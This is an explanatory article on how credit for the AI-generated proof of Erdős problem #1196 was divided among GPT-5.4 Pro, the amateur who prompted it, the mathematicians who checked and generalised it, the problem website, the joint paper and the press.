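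On 20 May, five weeks after Price's run, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. According to Quanta Magazine, he added, "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that," a comparison that includes the proof of #1196.

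### Whose idea was it?

The run's contribution was to use the von Mangoldt weights in a Lubell-style argument about primitive sets and to turn that combination into a complete proof. Combining them was the decisive step, and Price's prompt contained no hint of it. Most of the material came from earlier mathematicians. Erdős had chosen the weight 1/(n log n) and, with Sárközy and Szemerédi, posed the question. The chain argument followed Lubell's, and the identity and Mertens' estimate were standard tools.

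The claim that the combination was new rests on specialists' failure to find it in earlier work. This is good evidence, since Lichtman knew this literature better than almost anyone. Alexeev and colleagues write that the method "seems to have been overlooked by the prior literature". Price and Barreto's announcement about #333 had failed this kind of check within hours. An obscure precedent could still exist in the model's training data, but nobody in the thread pointed to one.

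The model deserves less credit for identifying the broader method in its proof. Tao wrote in the thread that the AI-generated paper had "inadvertently highlighted" the link to Markov processes, and that he could see "hints and precursors" of this link in older work. The model was working on one conjecture, and the mathematicians who read its proof identified a method they could use elsewhere.

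## What did the mathematicians add?

Mathematicians checked the model's proof, formalized it in Lean with the help of software, explained why it worked and generalized its method. Only the checking and formalizing tested whether the model had proved the conjecture. The explanation and generalization take up most of the joint paper. Without them, the result would have been a correct answer to one question, written too badly for many people to learn from it.

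### Recognizing and checking the proof

Barreto made the first informed judgement of the result. Scientific American reports that he realized it was special when he read Price's message, and that the experts he notified soon took notice. BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (2026) reports that Lichtman received the answer in an unexpected email.

After the false alarm over #333, Barreto asked the site's users to search the literature more thoroughly on problems still marked as open. He wrote that he had "fallen for this twice now", according to Quanta Magazine. He had more mathematical training than Price, but only people who knew the work on primitive sets could tell whether this proof was new.

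Specialists have little time to spare. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages, written and checked by an AI, that no human was going to read. Barreto's contacts helped get the proof of #1196 read, although Price's post on the problem page might have reached the same specialists without him.

The specialists first had to work out what the model's text meant, so they began checking and explaining the proof as a single task. Lichtman found the writing in the raw output "quite poor", but the argument was sound. The Decoder's early report shows that specialists took it seriously before the Lean check was complete.

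Barreto used Math Inc.'s software for the Lean version, which Alexeev and colleagues describe as a formalization of "a version of our proof". That version may differ from the model's original text, so Lean has certified the theorem but not necessarily every line the model wrote on 13 April.

Either of these two checks would have established that the conjecture was true. The Lean check could probably have been done without specialists, because the translation ran automatically and someone would only have had to confirm that a short Lean statement matched the original question. But Lean could not show that the method was new or that it would work on other problems.

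Physics World reports a disagreement about how much mathematicians gain from such checks. David Bessis, a former mathematician who now writes about the subject, argues that people cannot always read the proofs Lean can verify, so the field may lose the insight a new proof usually brings. François Charton of AxiomMath, a start-up that applies AI to mathematics, is more hopeful because software can translate a Lean proof back into language mathematicians can follow. Bessis's distinction between verifying a proof and understanding it fits #1196, where Lean confirmed the proof and people provided most of the explanation. His worry applies less to this case because people also had a prose proof to work from.

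### Rewriting the argument

Lichtman and Tao shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. Lichtman also put the proof and the older arguments in the same terms by pointing out, in the thread on Bloom's problem page, that Erdős's 1935 argument amounts to the Mertens chain.

Alexeev and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory of chains. They show how to reverse a chain so that it starts at a small number and moves up by multiplication, and they work out which weights allow this. They also restate the proof as a flow through a network. A participant in the thread found this version the cleanest because it uses the set's primitivity only once, to show that whatever flows into a member of the set must come from outside the collection of members and their divisors.

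The authors also used ChatGPT at this stage to search for earlier papers, proofread the text, write code for figures and run numerical experiments. Five of the paper's remarks grew out of suggestions from GPT, and the authors discarded several other suggestions. They describe the final proofs as "generated and reviewed by the human authors", with the AI-generated proofs as starting points where appropriate.

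Other people on the site work in a similar way. Wouter van Doorn, one of its most active contributors, works at a customer service company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine that AI should get most of the credit for many of his recent papers because the ideas were not his. He simplifies and generalizes those ideas, and says his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. Heise reports that Bloom saw #1196 as an example of how AI can supplement and enhance human research.

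### What the comment thread found

When sand flows down the von Mangoldt chain, fresh sand has to make up a small shortfall at each number. Tao conjectured that another weight, close to Erdős's 1/(n log n), would need no such correction. George Lowther proved that one exists, and Will Sawin and Barreto independently found a formula for it:

ν(n) = ∫₁^∞ log n / (ζ(s) nˢ) ds, for n > 1.

Here ζ(s) is the Riemann zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. The sum of ν(n) over any primitive set is at most 1, with no error term. Converting this bound back to Erdős's weight, 1/(n log n), introduces an error because ν(n) is a little smaller. For n near a million, ν(n) is about 92% of Erdős's weight.

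This conversion gives another proof of #1196, with the bound

1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x),

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the most prolific commenter on the site, used GPT to analyse a variant of the paper's first proof and replaced 2γ with γ. When x is a million, this lowers the main part of the bound from about 1.084 to 1.042.

Alexeev and colleagues expect the true error to be smaller still, but doubt that the von Mangoldt chain is the right tool to prove it. The chain can divide by 4 or 9 in one step, so it sometimes skips a primitive set it should meet. For instance, a path that goes straight from 12 to 3 misses every product of exactly two primes. They suggest that a much better bound might require the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when they wrote.

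The thread also produced what the paper calls the zeta process. For any s above 1, one can pick a whole number at random so that n comes up with probability 1/(ζ(s)nˢ). When s is large, the number is almost always 1, and larger numbers become more likely as s falls towards 1. One can link the picks for different values of s so that, as s falls, the number changes only by being multiplied by another whole number. This gives an endless chain of numbers, each dividing the next, that starts at 1 and visits each n > 1 with probability exactly ν(n).

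People and AI systems both contributed to this idea. It was implicit in several of the proofs from Arb's reruns. A participant had Google's Gemini compare those proofs with earlier work by the probabilist Richard Arratia and others. The participant credited the novelty to the AI proofs "together with subsequent human analysis", and used the process to sketch new proofs of known theorems about the sizes of prime factors. In his blog post, Tao describes the process as a hint of a "developmental anatomy of integers", a theory of how a number gains or loses prime factors over time. So far the theory is mostly a point of view, with few results.

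Sawin used the method to obtain similar results for polynomials over finite fields, and Ofir Gorodetsky, who had written with Lichtman on Erdős sums, did the same for permutations. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer another question of Erdős, #858, about sets that satisfy a weaker version of the primitive condition.

### From one theorem to six

The joint paper has six main theorems. Its disclosure of AI use divides the work on five of them between people and models.

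| Result | What it states | Status before April 2026 | Origin of the paper's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1196 | A primitive set with all members at least x has an Erdős sum of at most 1 + O(1/log x) | Open | Autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| #1217 | A sufficiently dense set contains an infinite chain of divisors with many members | Open | A similar run |
| #164 | The primes have the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set | Proved by Lichtman in 2022 | People supplied the chain and suggested two lemmas; GPT-5.4 Pro assisted |
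| Revised Banks–Martin conjecture | If every member has at least k prime factors, all from a given set of odd primes, the products of exactly k of those primes have the largest Erdős sum | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
| The prime 2 | A primitive set of even numbers has an Erdős sum of at most 1/(2 log 2), about 0.721 | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality | Limits the sum of 1/n over the members of a primitive set in a given range | Proved in 2004 | No AI contribution stated |

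The words "assisted" and "helped" could mean anything from doing a routine calculation to supplying the main idea. Tao's post gives only the range of methods, from fully autonomous queries to "traditional pen-and-paper calculations". In between, people sometimes suggested an inequality that AI tools then tested or proved.

**#1217.** This problem is about finding chains, which are sequences in which each number divides the next. A primitive set cannot contain chains. Let Δ be roughly the Erdős sum of a set's members up to x, divided by log log x, when x is large. If Δ is positive, then by the theorem the set contains an infinite chain that, for arbitrarily large x, has at least about Δ log log x terms up to x.

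A random upward chain meets about that many members on average, so for each such x some chain meets at least the average number. But different values of x might need different chains. Alexeev and colleagues solve this by bounding how much the number of members a chain meets can vary, which guarantees one chain that works for infinitely many x. The first proof came from an autonomous run like Price's, but the paper does not name the person who prompted it.

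The disclosure is most specific about what people did in the case of #164. The ordinary von Mangoldt chain can go from 8 to 1 without stopping at a prime. The paper's modified chain sends 8 to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3, with similar changes for all other powers of primes, so every route ends at a prime.

In the sand picture, all the sand comes to rest on the primes, with 1/(p log p) on each prime p. The Erdős sum of a primitive set cannot exceed this total. The two lemmas that people suggested help show that no number receives too much sand. The authors' rewritten proof of #1196 also uses one of them, so it includes some of the human work on #164, although the model had first proved the theorem alone.

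Specialists have long seen the Banks–Martin conjecture as a "master theorem" for the area. It says, for example, that if every number in a primitive set is a product of at least two primes, each of them 3 or 5, the set's Erdős sum is at most that of {9, 15, 25}, about 0.088. William Banks and Greg Martin originally allowed the prime 2 as well, but that version is false because it implies that the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly k prime factors never rises as k grows. These sums approach 1 from below, so they must rise at some point.

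Lichtman had proposed the corrected version of the conjecture in his 2022 paper, before GPT-5.5 Pro helped to prove it. The proof uses a chain that divides by only one prime at a time, so it cannot skip the products of exactly k primes. The chain's probabilities involve the factor p/(p − 2), which is undefined for p = 2, the prime that the corrected conjecture excludes. The theorem also implies the original form of #1196, though without the explicit error bound.

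Lichtman had already shown that, for any odd prime p, a primitive set whose members all have p as their smallest prime factor has an Erdős sum no larger than that of {p}. The paper proves the same for p = 2. The authors halve every member of the set and run the ordinary von Mangoldt chain with a slightly different weight. This gives another proof of #164, because one can group the members of any primitive set by their smallest prime factor and add up the bounds.

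Lichtman told Scientific American that he had felt since graduate school that the problems in this area belonged together, and these results support that view. But Alexeev and colleagues could not use the method to recover the best known constant in one classical inequality. They also found no way to apply it to #143, which asks a similar question about real numbers, because real numbers lack a comparable structure of divisors.

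Alexeev formalized the new proof of #164 in Lean with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In his post, Tao counts two of the six theorems as formalized, but the paper's remarks indicate that three are, because Alexeev's code also covers the case of the prime 2. Lichtman's publication list, *Research articles*, now lists the paper as submitted.

### Individual contributions

The disclosure does not specify which of the eight authors did which part of the human work. Other parts of the paper and the press reports describe some of what Price, Barreto, Alexeev, Lichtman and Tao did.

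The paper, Tao's post and the press coverage don't specify what three of the paper's authors, Yanyang Li, Jibran Iqbal Shah and Quanyu Tang, did. Alexeev and colleagues write that they were among the people who shared and discussed key ideas on Bloom's website, so the three may have contributed there. The paper also credits Sawin, Lowther and Sothanaphan each with a specific piece of mathematics, but they are not among its authors.

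## How do the problem website and the joint paper word the credit?

Thomas Bloom's problem page credits GPT-5.4 Pro with solving #1196. The joint paper lists eight authors, all human. The two records are compatible because Bloom credits the source of the first proof, while an author list identifies who is responsible for a text. Some of the paper's wording is harder to reconcile with the page. In the abstract, the authors say they prove the conjecture, and they mention GPT-5.4 Pro only as the source of a suggestion.

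### The problem page

In his short entry on #1196, Bloom attributes the conjecture to Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi and gives Lichtman's earlier bound. He then describes the problem as "solved by GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price), which proved" the new bound.

Bloom credits the model in strong terms, using "solved" and "proved" without a qualifier. He also uses "proved" for people, writing in the same entry that Lichtman "has proved" the earlier bound and that Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong "have proved" a precise estimate for the numbers with exactly k prime factors. Each human result has a bracketed reference to a publication, but the model's proof has none, presumably because nobody had published it as a separate paper.

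Price's name is in brackets with the verb "prompted", which credits him with starting the run but not with any mathematics. This matches the published chat. But "prompted" could describe someone who sent one general message or someone who spent weeks correcting a model's mistakes. Adamczewski and Bloom raise this difficulty about AI proofs in general, writing that when the prompts stay private, human insight "may have steered the search to an unknown degree". The ambiguity matters little here because anyone can read the chat.

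A separate line lower down reads "Additional thanks to: Liam Price". Bloom doesn't explain the thanks, but Price had posted the solution on the site, which would be enough to justify them. The line names nobody else, not even Barreto, who alerted the experts.

Bloom then cites the joint paper as "an account of this proof and the method". "This proof" is the model's, so his wording implies that the eight authors explained something that already existed. "Account" understates what is in a paper with five other main theorems, but the entry is only about #1196. Bloom lists all eight surnames, including Price's, which "Alexeev et al." would leave out. His reference key, ABLLPSTT26, also has an initial for each author.

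The entry omits several contributors. Bloom refers readers to the comments "for further refinements and discussion" without naming Sawin, Lowther or anyone else who supplied them. A banner at the top marks the problem as solved, with a proof verified in Lean, but doesn't name who verified it. The entry also omits OpenAI, although its product gets the main credit.

On the page, Bloom also asks people who refer to the problem to cite Erdős's original sources, and those who want to acknowledge the website to cite "T. F. Bloom, Erdős Problem #1196". Someone who follows both instructions credits Erdős with the question and Bloom with the page, but mentions neither the model nor Price. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom used ChatGPT to write the site's code, yet the recommended citation names only him. Few people would object, since he chose the problems and decides what each entry contains.

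### Bloom's practice

Bloom does not seem to have publicly explained his wording of the credit, and the site has no visible rule on how to credit AI. According to the notice under the comment thread, users are responsible for their own comments and are asked to keep posts "mathematical and on topic".

His other writing shows that he chose this wording deliberately. In his part of the benchmark paper with Adamczewski, which came out months later, he repeatedly describes problems as "solved by AI", whether they are obscure problems with routine solutions or famous ones. He calls the solutions to #90 (the unit distance conjecture), #146 and #183 "a watershed moment", but does not include #1196. So when Bloom writes that a problem was "solved by" a model, he is describing where the solution came from, not judging its importance.

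A complaint Bloom made to Quanta Magazine may help explain this wording. He imitated people who post long AI-written papers: "I solved this theorem; I got AI to generate the proof". These people say that they "solved" the problem, while on the page for #1196 Bloom writes that the model "solved" it and the person "prompted" the model. Bloom did not make this connection himself, so it is only a guess at his motive.

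As of early June, the entry had last been edited on 12 May 2026. The sentence about the joint paper must have been added in May, because the paper appeared at the start of that month. The words about GPT-5.4 Pro and Price could go back to April, when the site first listed the problem as solved. They also matter beyond the site because Epoch AI, for example, refers readers of its benchmark page to Bloom's entries for the history of each problem.

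People in the comment thread credit models more casually. After the joint paper came out, one participant had ChatGPT draw a poster about it titled "The Glorious One plus Eight", apparently meaning the model and the eight authors. Another listed the poster's mathematical errors and added, "Credit to GPT-5.5 Thinking for discussion."

### The author list and the abstract

The paper's author list follows the usual rule that an AI tool cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a blog post about the unit distance proof, most publishers accept this position of the Committee on Publication Ethics.

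Responsibility matters more for the paper than for the problem page. Bloom can name a model as the solver without anyone having to vouch for the proof, because Lean has checked the theorem. The paper also contains a history of the subject, many remarks and several theorems that no computer had checked when it appeared, and someone has to correct any mistakes readers find in those parts.

The abstract is more open to criticism. In its second sentence, Alexeev and colleagues write, "We introduce a new method", and call it "suggested from output of GPT-5.4 Pro". Few papers mention a model so early, so the authors were not hiding its part. But "suggested from output of" is weaker than "suggested by", because it implies that people extracted the method from the output. That wording is fair for the general theory of chains, which people did develop, but too weak for the von Mangoldt weights, which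 were already in the model's text.

In his blog post about the paper, Tao uses the same verb for the AI's solution, writing that it "introduced a proof technique". He writes that the authors "develop the Markov chain approach more systematically". This division of credit fits the evidence better than the abstract does, although Tao is an author of both.

The abstract continues with "we prove two 1966 conjectures", which are #1196 and #1217. The first proofs of both came from autonomous AI runs. Someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that eight people proved #1196 after a useful hint from a model.

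"We prove" is still literally true, since the paper contains complete proofs of both conjectures and mathematicians often prove theorems that others have already proved. But when the earlier proof came from people, the authors acknowledge it beside the theorem. Under #164 they write that Lichtman "first solved" the conjecture and that "we provide a shorter proof here". They likewise introduce the inequality of Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy as a result those three "first established".

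The discussion directly under the theorem on #1196 has no such sentence about GPT-5.4 Pro. The authors give Lichtman's earlier bound and write "our proof" when they mention the Lean formalization. Shortly before the theorem, they point to the disclosure at the end of the paper and note that several results involved "various levels of AI assistance", an odd description of a run in which nobody helped the model.

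The lack of a publication to cite may explain part of this. Lichtman's proof of #164 is a journal article, while the model's proof of #1196 was a ChatGPT conversation and a post on a website. The reference list has no entry for the model's proof, but it lists two Lean formalizations under the names of Alexeev and Math Inc., although AI systems generated the code for both. The authors could have cited the conversation in the same way, since they link to it in a footnote to the disclosure. One sentence under the theorem would have made the paper consistent with the problem page.

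### The name on the theorem

The paper labels the result "Theorem 1.1 (Erdős–Sárközy–Szemerédi, #1196)". These are the names of the people who posed the conjecture, though a newcomer might think they proved it. Mathematicians use such labels in both ways. In his post, Tao names one theorem after Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy, who proved it, and the next, #1217, after the three people who asked the question.

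Naming is a lasting form of credit in mathematics. The eight authors named the two main chains after von Mangoldt and Mertens, whose nineteenth-century work supplied the ingredients. No theorem or chain is named after Price, the model, or the authors as a group.

### Verbs for people and for models

The fullest statement of credit is in the last section before the references, "Acknowledgments and AI disclosure". Alexeev and colleagues add further details in footnotes and in the main text. They describe the main pieces of work on #1196, and some related results, as follows:

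| Piece of work | Wording in the paper | Who or what gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| First proof of #1196 | "generated by an autonomous run" | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| First proof of #1217 | "a similar run also established" it | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Later proofs of #1196 | "generated by Arb Research using GPT-5.4" | Arb Research |
| Answer to #858 | "Przemek Chojecki, using GPT-5.4" | Chojecki |
| Final proofs in the paper | "generated and reviewed by the human authors" | The eight authors |
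| Lean version of #1196 | "formalized in Lean by Math Inc." | Math Inc. |
| Existence of the exact weight ν(n) | "conjectured by the eighth author and established by George Lowther" | Tao and Lowther |
| Formula for ν(n) | "discovered independently by Will Sawin and the second author" | Sawin and Barreto |

Some of the same verbs are used for both people and models. "Generated" describes the model's first proof and also the authors' final ones. "Established" describes a run of the model in one place and Lowther's work in another. "Conjectured" and "discovered" are used only for people here. So is "reviewed", although the authors also had ChatGPT proofread the paper.

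The authors describe Arb Research's role very differently from Price's. Arb gave the same problem to the same model, and the authors write in the footnote that Arb generated the proofs using GPT-5.4. In the disclosure, they write that the run generated the proof and do not mention that Price started it. To be consistent, they could have written either that Price generated the first proof using GPT-5.4 Pro or that Arb's proofs came from ten more runs of the model. Nothing suggests that they intended the contrast, but it shows how easily a choice of grammar can shift credit between a prompter and a model.

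The authors also refer to "the human authors" only as a group. Price could not check even the model's first proof, so it is hard to see how he could have reviewed the final proofs as Tao or Lichtman could. The sentence is reasonable as a statement about the group, but readers cannot tell from it which authors checked what.

"Autonomous" also needs some care, because a person still chose the problem and passed on the answer. Bloom's "prompted by Price" shows that human role, while "autonomous run" makes it clear that Price did not steer the model.

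### Footnotes and thanks

Barreto and Sawin found the formula for ν(n), but only Barreto is an author of the joint paper. Barreto's other work on the proof may explain the difference, or Sawin may have declined an invitation to join. The paper does not explain how authorship was decided. Its main text names Sawin again, with Gorodetsky, for carrying the results over to other settings. Lowther's credit for the existence of the weight is in a footnote, as is Arb's for its proofs.

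A separate footnote on GPT lists by number the five remarks that grew out of its suggestions. One of them extends the bound on the Erdős sum to sets in which no chain has more than h members, and the bound is then h times as large.

Another of the five contains what the authors call a "cut-capacity inequality". In the sand picture, it says that for any collection of numbers, the amount of sand passing through the members of a primitive set inside the collection cannot exceed the amount flowing out of the collection. #1196 follows when the collection is all the numbers from x upwards.

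The remark does not mention GPT, so a reader would learn of GPT's part only from the footnote several pages later. In the comment thread, a participant has already tried to apply the inequality to a new problem and refers to it only by its name. If others use the inequality, they will probably cite the joint paper, and GPT's part in it will be easy to miss.

In the last section, the authors thank Bloom, which is the normal form of credit for someone who had no part in writing the paper. They also disclose their use of GPT-5.4 Pro there, but do not thank it. The same section contains Tao's funding acknowledgments.

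### Tao's description of the paper

Tao describes the paper in his blog post as the group's efforts to "digest and document the recent flurry of developments" around #1196. This wording is close to Bloom's "account" and more modest than the abstract's "we prove".

Tao is as direct as Bloom about who came first, writing that the problem "was first solved by an autonomous AI query (by the fifth author)". As on the problem page, AI gets the main credit and the person is in brackets. Tao's sentence doesn't name GPT-5.4 Pro or Price, though Bloom names both. "Query" describes something a person does, so Tao's phrase attributes slightly more of the action to Price than "prompted by" does.

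Later in the post, Tao is less consistent, attributing the key innovation to "the AI-assisted proofs" although the first of those proofs came from the run he had just called autonomous. "AI-assisted" suggests a person working with a tool, which describes the paper's proof of #164 much better than the original proof of #1196.

Any of this wording could still change. Bloom can edit his entry at any time, which is one reason his recommended citation includes the date of access. The authors can revise their abstract and disclosure, and a journal may ask them to.

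## Whom did news reports and companies name as the solver?

Reporters disagreed about who solved #1196, and several gave more than one answer in the same article. Of ten headlines from 2026, three credit an amateur with the solution, five credit AI or a particular model, and one credits mathematicians with the discovery. In a post on X on 28 April, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the problem "was solved with help from GPT-5.4 Pro" but did not say who received the help.

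### Ten reports

The ten reports draw on far fewer interviews. Scientific American interviewed Price, Lichtman and Tao in April, and other outlets reused what they said, including Heise in Germany and the technology site Futurism, in Landymore's *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT*. Tech and Business' *Amateur uses ChatGPT to solve 60-year-old Erdős mathematics problem* is a news aggregator's summary of the Scientific American article. The BBC also interviewed Price and Lichtman, and Linternaute's *Mathématiques* (2026), an article on a French news portal, takes its quotations from the BBC. Hi-News.ru's Russian headline, *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026), means "How ChatGPT solved a problem that mathematicians struggled with for 60 years".

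| Report | Date in 2026 | Solver in the headline | Wording in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | April | GPT-5.4 Pro | The model "has apparently solved" it |
| Scientific American | Late April | An amateur, "by asking AI" | Price "solved—or prompted ChatGPT to solve" it |
| Tech and Business | Late April | An amateur who "uses ChatGPT" | A 23-year-old "has cracked" it |
| Heise | Late April | AI | Price "has solved" it "with a single prompt" |
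| Landymore | Late April | Mathematicians "using ChatGPT" | Price "seemingly stumbled on a solution" |
| Hi-News.ru | 1 May | ChatGPT | A 23-year-old asked, and the neural network managed it |
| Castelvecchi | 21 May | Nobody | Price "got" ChatGPT "to solve" it |
| Physics World | 29 May | AI, in "AI-led solutions" | It "was solved after" Price gave the model the problem |
| Quanta Magazine | August | AI, to which the problems "are falling" | Price and Barreto co-wrote a paper "resolving" it |
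| Linternaute | 30 September | An amateur | Price is the "author of this feat", with the help of AI |

Reporters in this sample had the same facts, and often the same quotations, but named different solvers. The sample is not systematic, so it does not show how most of the press worded the credit.

Scientific American names the solver differently within one article. It credits an amateur in the headline, an AI that "has proved a conjecture" in the line underneath, and Price, who "just cracked" the problem, in the first sentence. It later corrects "solved" by adding "or prompted ChatGPT to solve", which is the most accurate of these descriptions.

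The magazine's headline seems to have changed after publication. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, by the magazine's reporter Howlett (2026), links to the article at a web address containing the words "amateur armed with ChatGPT vibe maths a 60-year-old problem". On Hacker News, pr337h4m posted the article under a title that also begins "Amateur armed with ChatGPT". To "vibe math" is to let an AI do the mathematics, as "vibe coders" let it write their programs. If that was the first headline, the editors replaced "vibe maths", an odd but fairly exact verb, with "solved", which gives Price more credit. Their note of 28 April mentions only the corrected description of the Erdős sum and a clarification of Lichtman's full name.

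In July, Howlett reported that OpenAI itself, rather than an amateur, had used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a famous problem about networks. The headline named ChatGPT as the prover, but in the first sentence Howlett wrote that OpenAI had used the model to solve the problem. The earlier headline may have named the amateur as the solver because an unknown 23-year-old makes a better story than a company testing its own product, though one pair of headlines is little evidence.

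### What the reports leave out

The Decoder's early report does not mention Price. Its readers could easily have assumed that OpenAI had run the model itself, especially since the only other participants it names are Tao and Barreto, and it introduces Barreto as a future OpenAI employee. It quotes their opinions of the proof but omits that Barreto had passed the proof on to experts.

Accounts omit Barreto more often than anyone else directly involved. Heise, Landymore, Physics World and Linternaute do not mention him. In Linternaute's account, Lichtman opens his inbox one morning and finds that an amateur claims to have solved the problem. Leaving Barreto out makes it seem that Price recognized the value of the result on his own and knew whom to tell. Scientific American reports Barreto's part and gives a better idea of how much Price relied on him.

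Reports also differ over who checked the proof. Hi-News.ru names Tao, and Linternaute names Lichtman. Heise mentions the Lean check but not who carried it out. Of the three long features, only Castelvecchi's connects Barreto with that check. None of the three mentions Sawin or Lowther, who worked on the exact weight.

Some reports also omit the model's name. Quanta Magazine describes the joint paper as one of Price and Barreto's "more significant results" and lists Tao and Lichtman among their co-authors, but never mentions GPT-5.4 Pro. The article is about AI solving Erdős problems, so readers will guess that AI had some part in this one, but they won't learn that the first proof came from an autonomous run. Linternaute refers only to "an artificial intelligence", without naming the model or the company behind it.

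Heise covers earlier work most thoroughly, giving Lichtman's previous bound and explaining that this bound left a gap of about 40 per cent. Linternaute says the AI "exhumed" a method neglected in the literature, which suggests that the proof was already in an old paper, though specialists knew of no such paper.

How a report assigned credit seems to have depended more on the kind of article than on its date. Features about AI and mathematics named AI in their headlines, if they named a solver there at all, and treated Price as an example, while human-interest stories put the amateur first. Reports did not become consistently more careful after the joint paper came out in early May. Castelvecchi cites the paper and Quanta bases its credit on it, but Physics World does not mention it. Linternaute's article, the latest of the ten, comes closest to the simple story of an amateur who beat an expert.

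### Errors that affect the credit

Physics World says Price is in the United States, but he is in England. The error suggests that the magazine had not spoken to him.

Physics World makes a more serious mistake about the mathematics. It reports that Erdős framed the problem in terms of probability, that human mathematicians followed him, and that the model found another route. Castelvecchi reports that later mathematicians translated the problem into probability and that the model went back to the original language. Castelvecchi is right about the starting point, because Erdős's question is about a sum over whole numbers and contains no probability. Both accounts credit the model with avoiding probability, whereas Heise reports that its surprising step was to introduce random processes.

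Price told Scientific American, "I didn't know what the problem was", meaning that he had not known its history when he entered it. Heise published its article in German and then translated it into English, which changed the quotation to "I don't even know what this problem is", still attributed to Scientific American. The present tense makes him sound as if he still didn't know what the problem was after the mathematicians had explained it.

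In Linternaute's French version of the BBC interview, Price says that he thought up a clever question, gave it to the AI and received a solution after about 80 minutes. Taken literally, this credits him with Erdős's question. He more likely meant a clever prompt, and the French word for "question" may be a translator's choice. Even then, the few general instructions in the published chat are hard to call clever.

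### How the participants described their own parts

Price consistently credits the AI with producing the solution. He says he chose a problem and asked the AI about it, and he was casual even about that when he spoke to Scientific American. He doesn't claim to have proved anything in any of the quotations, and the verbs "cracked" and "solved" come from the reporters.

Barreto makes a larger claim for prompting as a skill. He told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2, an earlier model, made little progress if the pair told it that a problem was unsolved. They therefore learned to word their prompts so that a problem seemed easier than it was, which Barreto called "gaslighting" the model. The prompt for #1196 partly fits this description. It presents the conjecture as a test and does not mention that it is open, but it also says that the proof may need new ideas, which does not make the task sound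 easy. How much this technique still mattered with GPT-5.4 Pro is unknown.

Lichtman presents himself as a judge of the proof. According to Linternaute, he was skeptical at first, then spent about an hour on the raw output and concluded that the reasoning was correct and the idea excellent. He complained that the writing was "quite poor", and it took an expert to follow it, but that hour was enough for him. He also told the BBC that AI was beginning to work as a kind of collaborator for exchanging ideas and getting comments. This describes his own later use of AI better than it describes 13 April, when the model worked alone.

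Linternaute's headline says Lichtman worked for seven years on a puzzle that an amateur then solved, but the article itself divides the time into four years on #164, which Lichtman solved himself, and three on #1196. Lichtman had written on X that he had been thinking about #1196 for seven years, so the two periods probably overlapped. Anyone who reads only the headline will learn that an amateur beat him to a solution, but not that he had already proved #164.

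Tao told Scientific American, "We have discovered a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy." He was talking about the general method, which he and others developed. But Landymore placed the quote directly under a headline about mathematicians' discovery, where Tao's "we" seems to apply to solving the problem as well.

### What OpenAI and its staff wrote and said

OpenAI's post uses the phrase "with help from", which is surprisingly modest for a company describing its own product. The phrase fits a person who works on a problem and consults a model along the way, but nobody worked on #1196 like that on the day of the run. The post also omits Price, Barreto and the problem number.

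In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" Erdős problems (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). The model had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. OpenAI may have chosen its words carefully in April because of this episode, although this is a guess.

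The April post advertised OpenAI's podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* The guests, Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, mathematicians who now work for OpenAI, give AI more credit than the post does. Bubeck says there are now more than ten completely new solutions to Erdős problems, "some by ChatGPT and some by our internal models". He does not mention who prompted ChatGPT. He also says people misunderstood his own post about the ten solutions from October. That account is generous, since Weil's post had described the problems as unsolved.

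Ryu recalls an open problem about a well-known optimization algorithm, which he worked on with ChatGPT as a professor, before he joined OpenAI. He had already spent more than 40 hours on it without AI. With ChatGPT he needed about 12 hours over three days, during which he corrected its errors and pointed it towards approaches he thought were new. He calls this one of the earliest cases of an open problem "being solved by AI". Yet a problem that the model solved from a single prompt was described as solved with its help, so OpenAI evidently has no fixed rule for such phrases.

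Neither guest names Price or #1196. Bubeck argues that results like these depend on his and his colleagues' years of training, and that one does not see thousands of "non-mathematicians suddenly being able to prove new results". He mentions amateurs who posted long proofs that turned out to be wrong. His warning is fair, and Bloom has made a similar complaint. But OpenAI advertised the episode with a proof that a non-mathematician had obtained. The guests may have recorded the episode before the run, which would explain the mismatch.

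Bloom, by contrast, told Quanta he was surprised how many of the spring's new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups had all been working on the problems. By his account, people outside the companies deserve a good deal of credit for these results, though perhaps more for persistence than for expertise.

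### Who had an interest in the answer?

Several people who praised or explained the proof had ties to companies that stood to gain from it. The weakest tie is the gift of ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to Price and Barreto. Scientific American attributes the gift to "an AI researcher" without naming the researcher or an employer, so there is no basis for treating the subscriptions as payment from OpenAI.

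Barreto's tie to OpenAI is stronger, because he was expecting to join its AI for Science team when he praised the model's creative step in the forum. The Decoder mentions this in the same sentence as his opinion. Scientific American, Castelvecchi and Quanta introduce him as a Cambridge undergraduate and do not mention the job, although in August Quanta may have had no reason to think it relevant.

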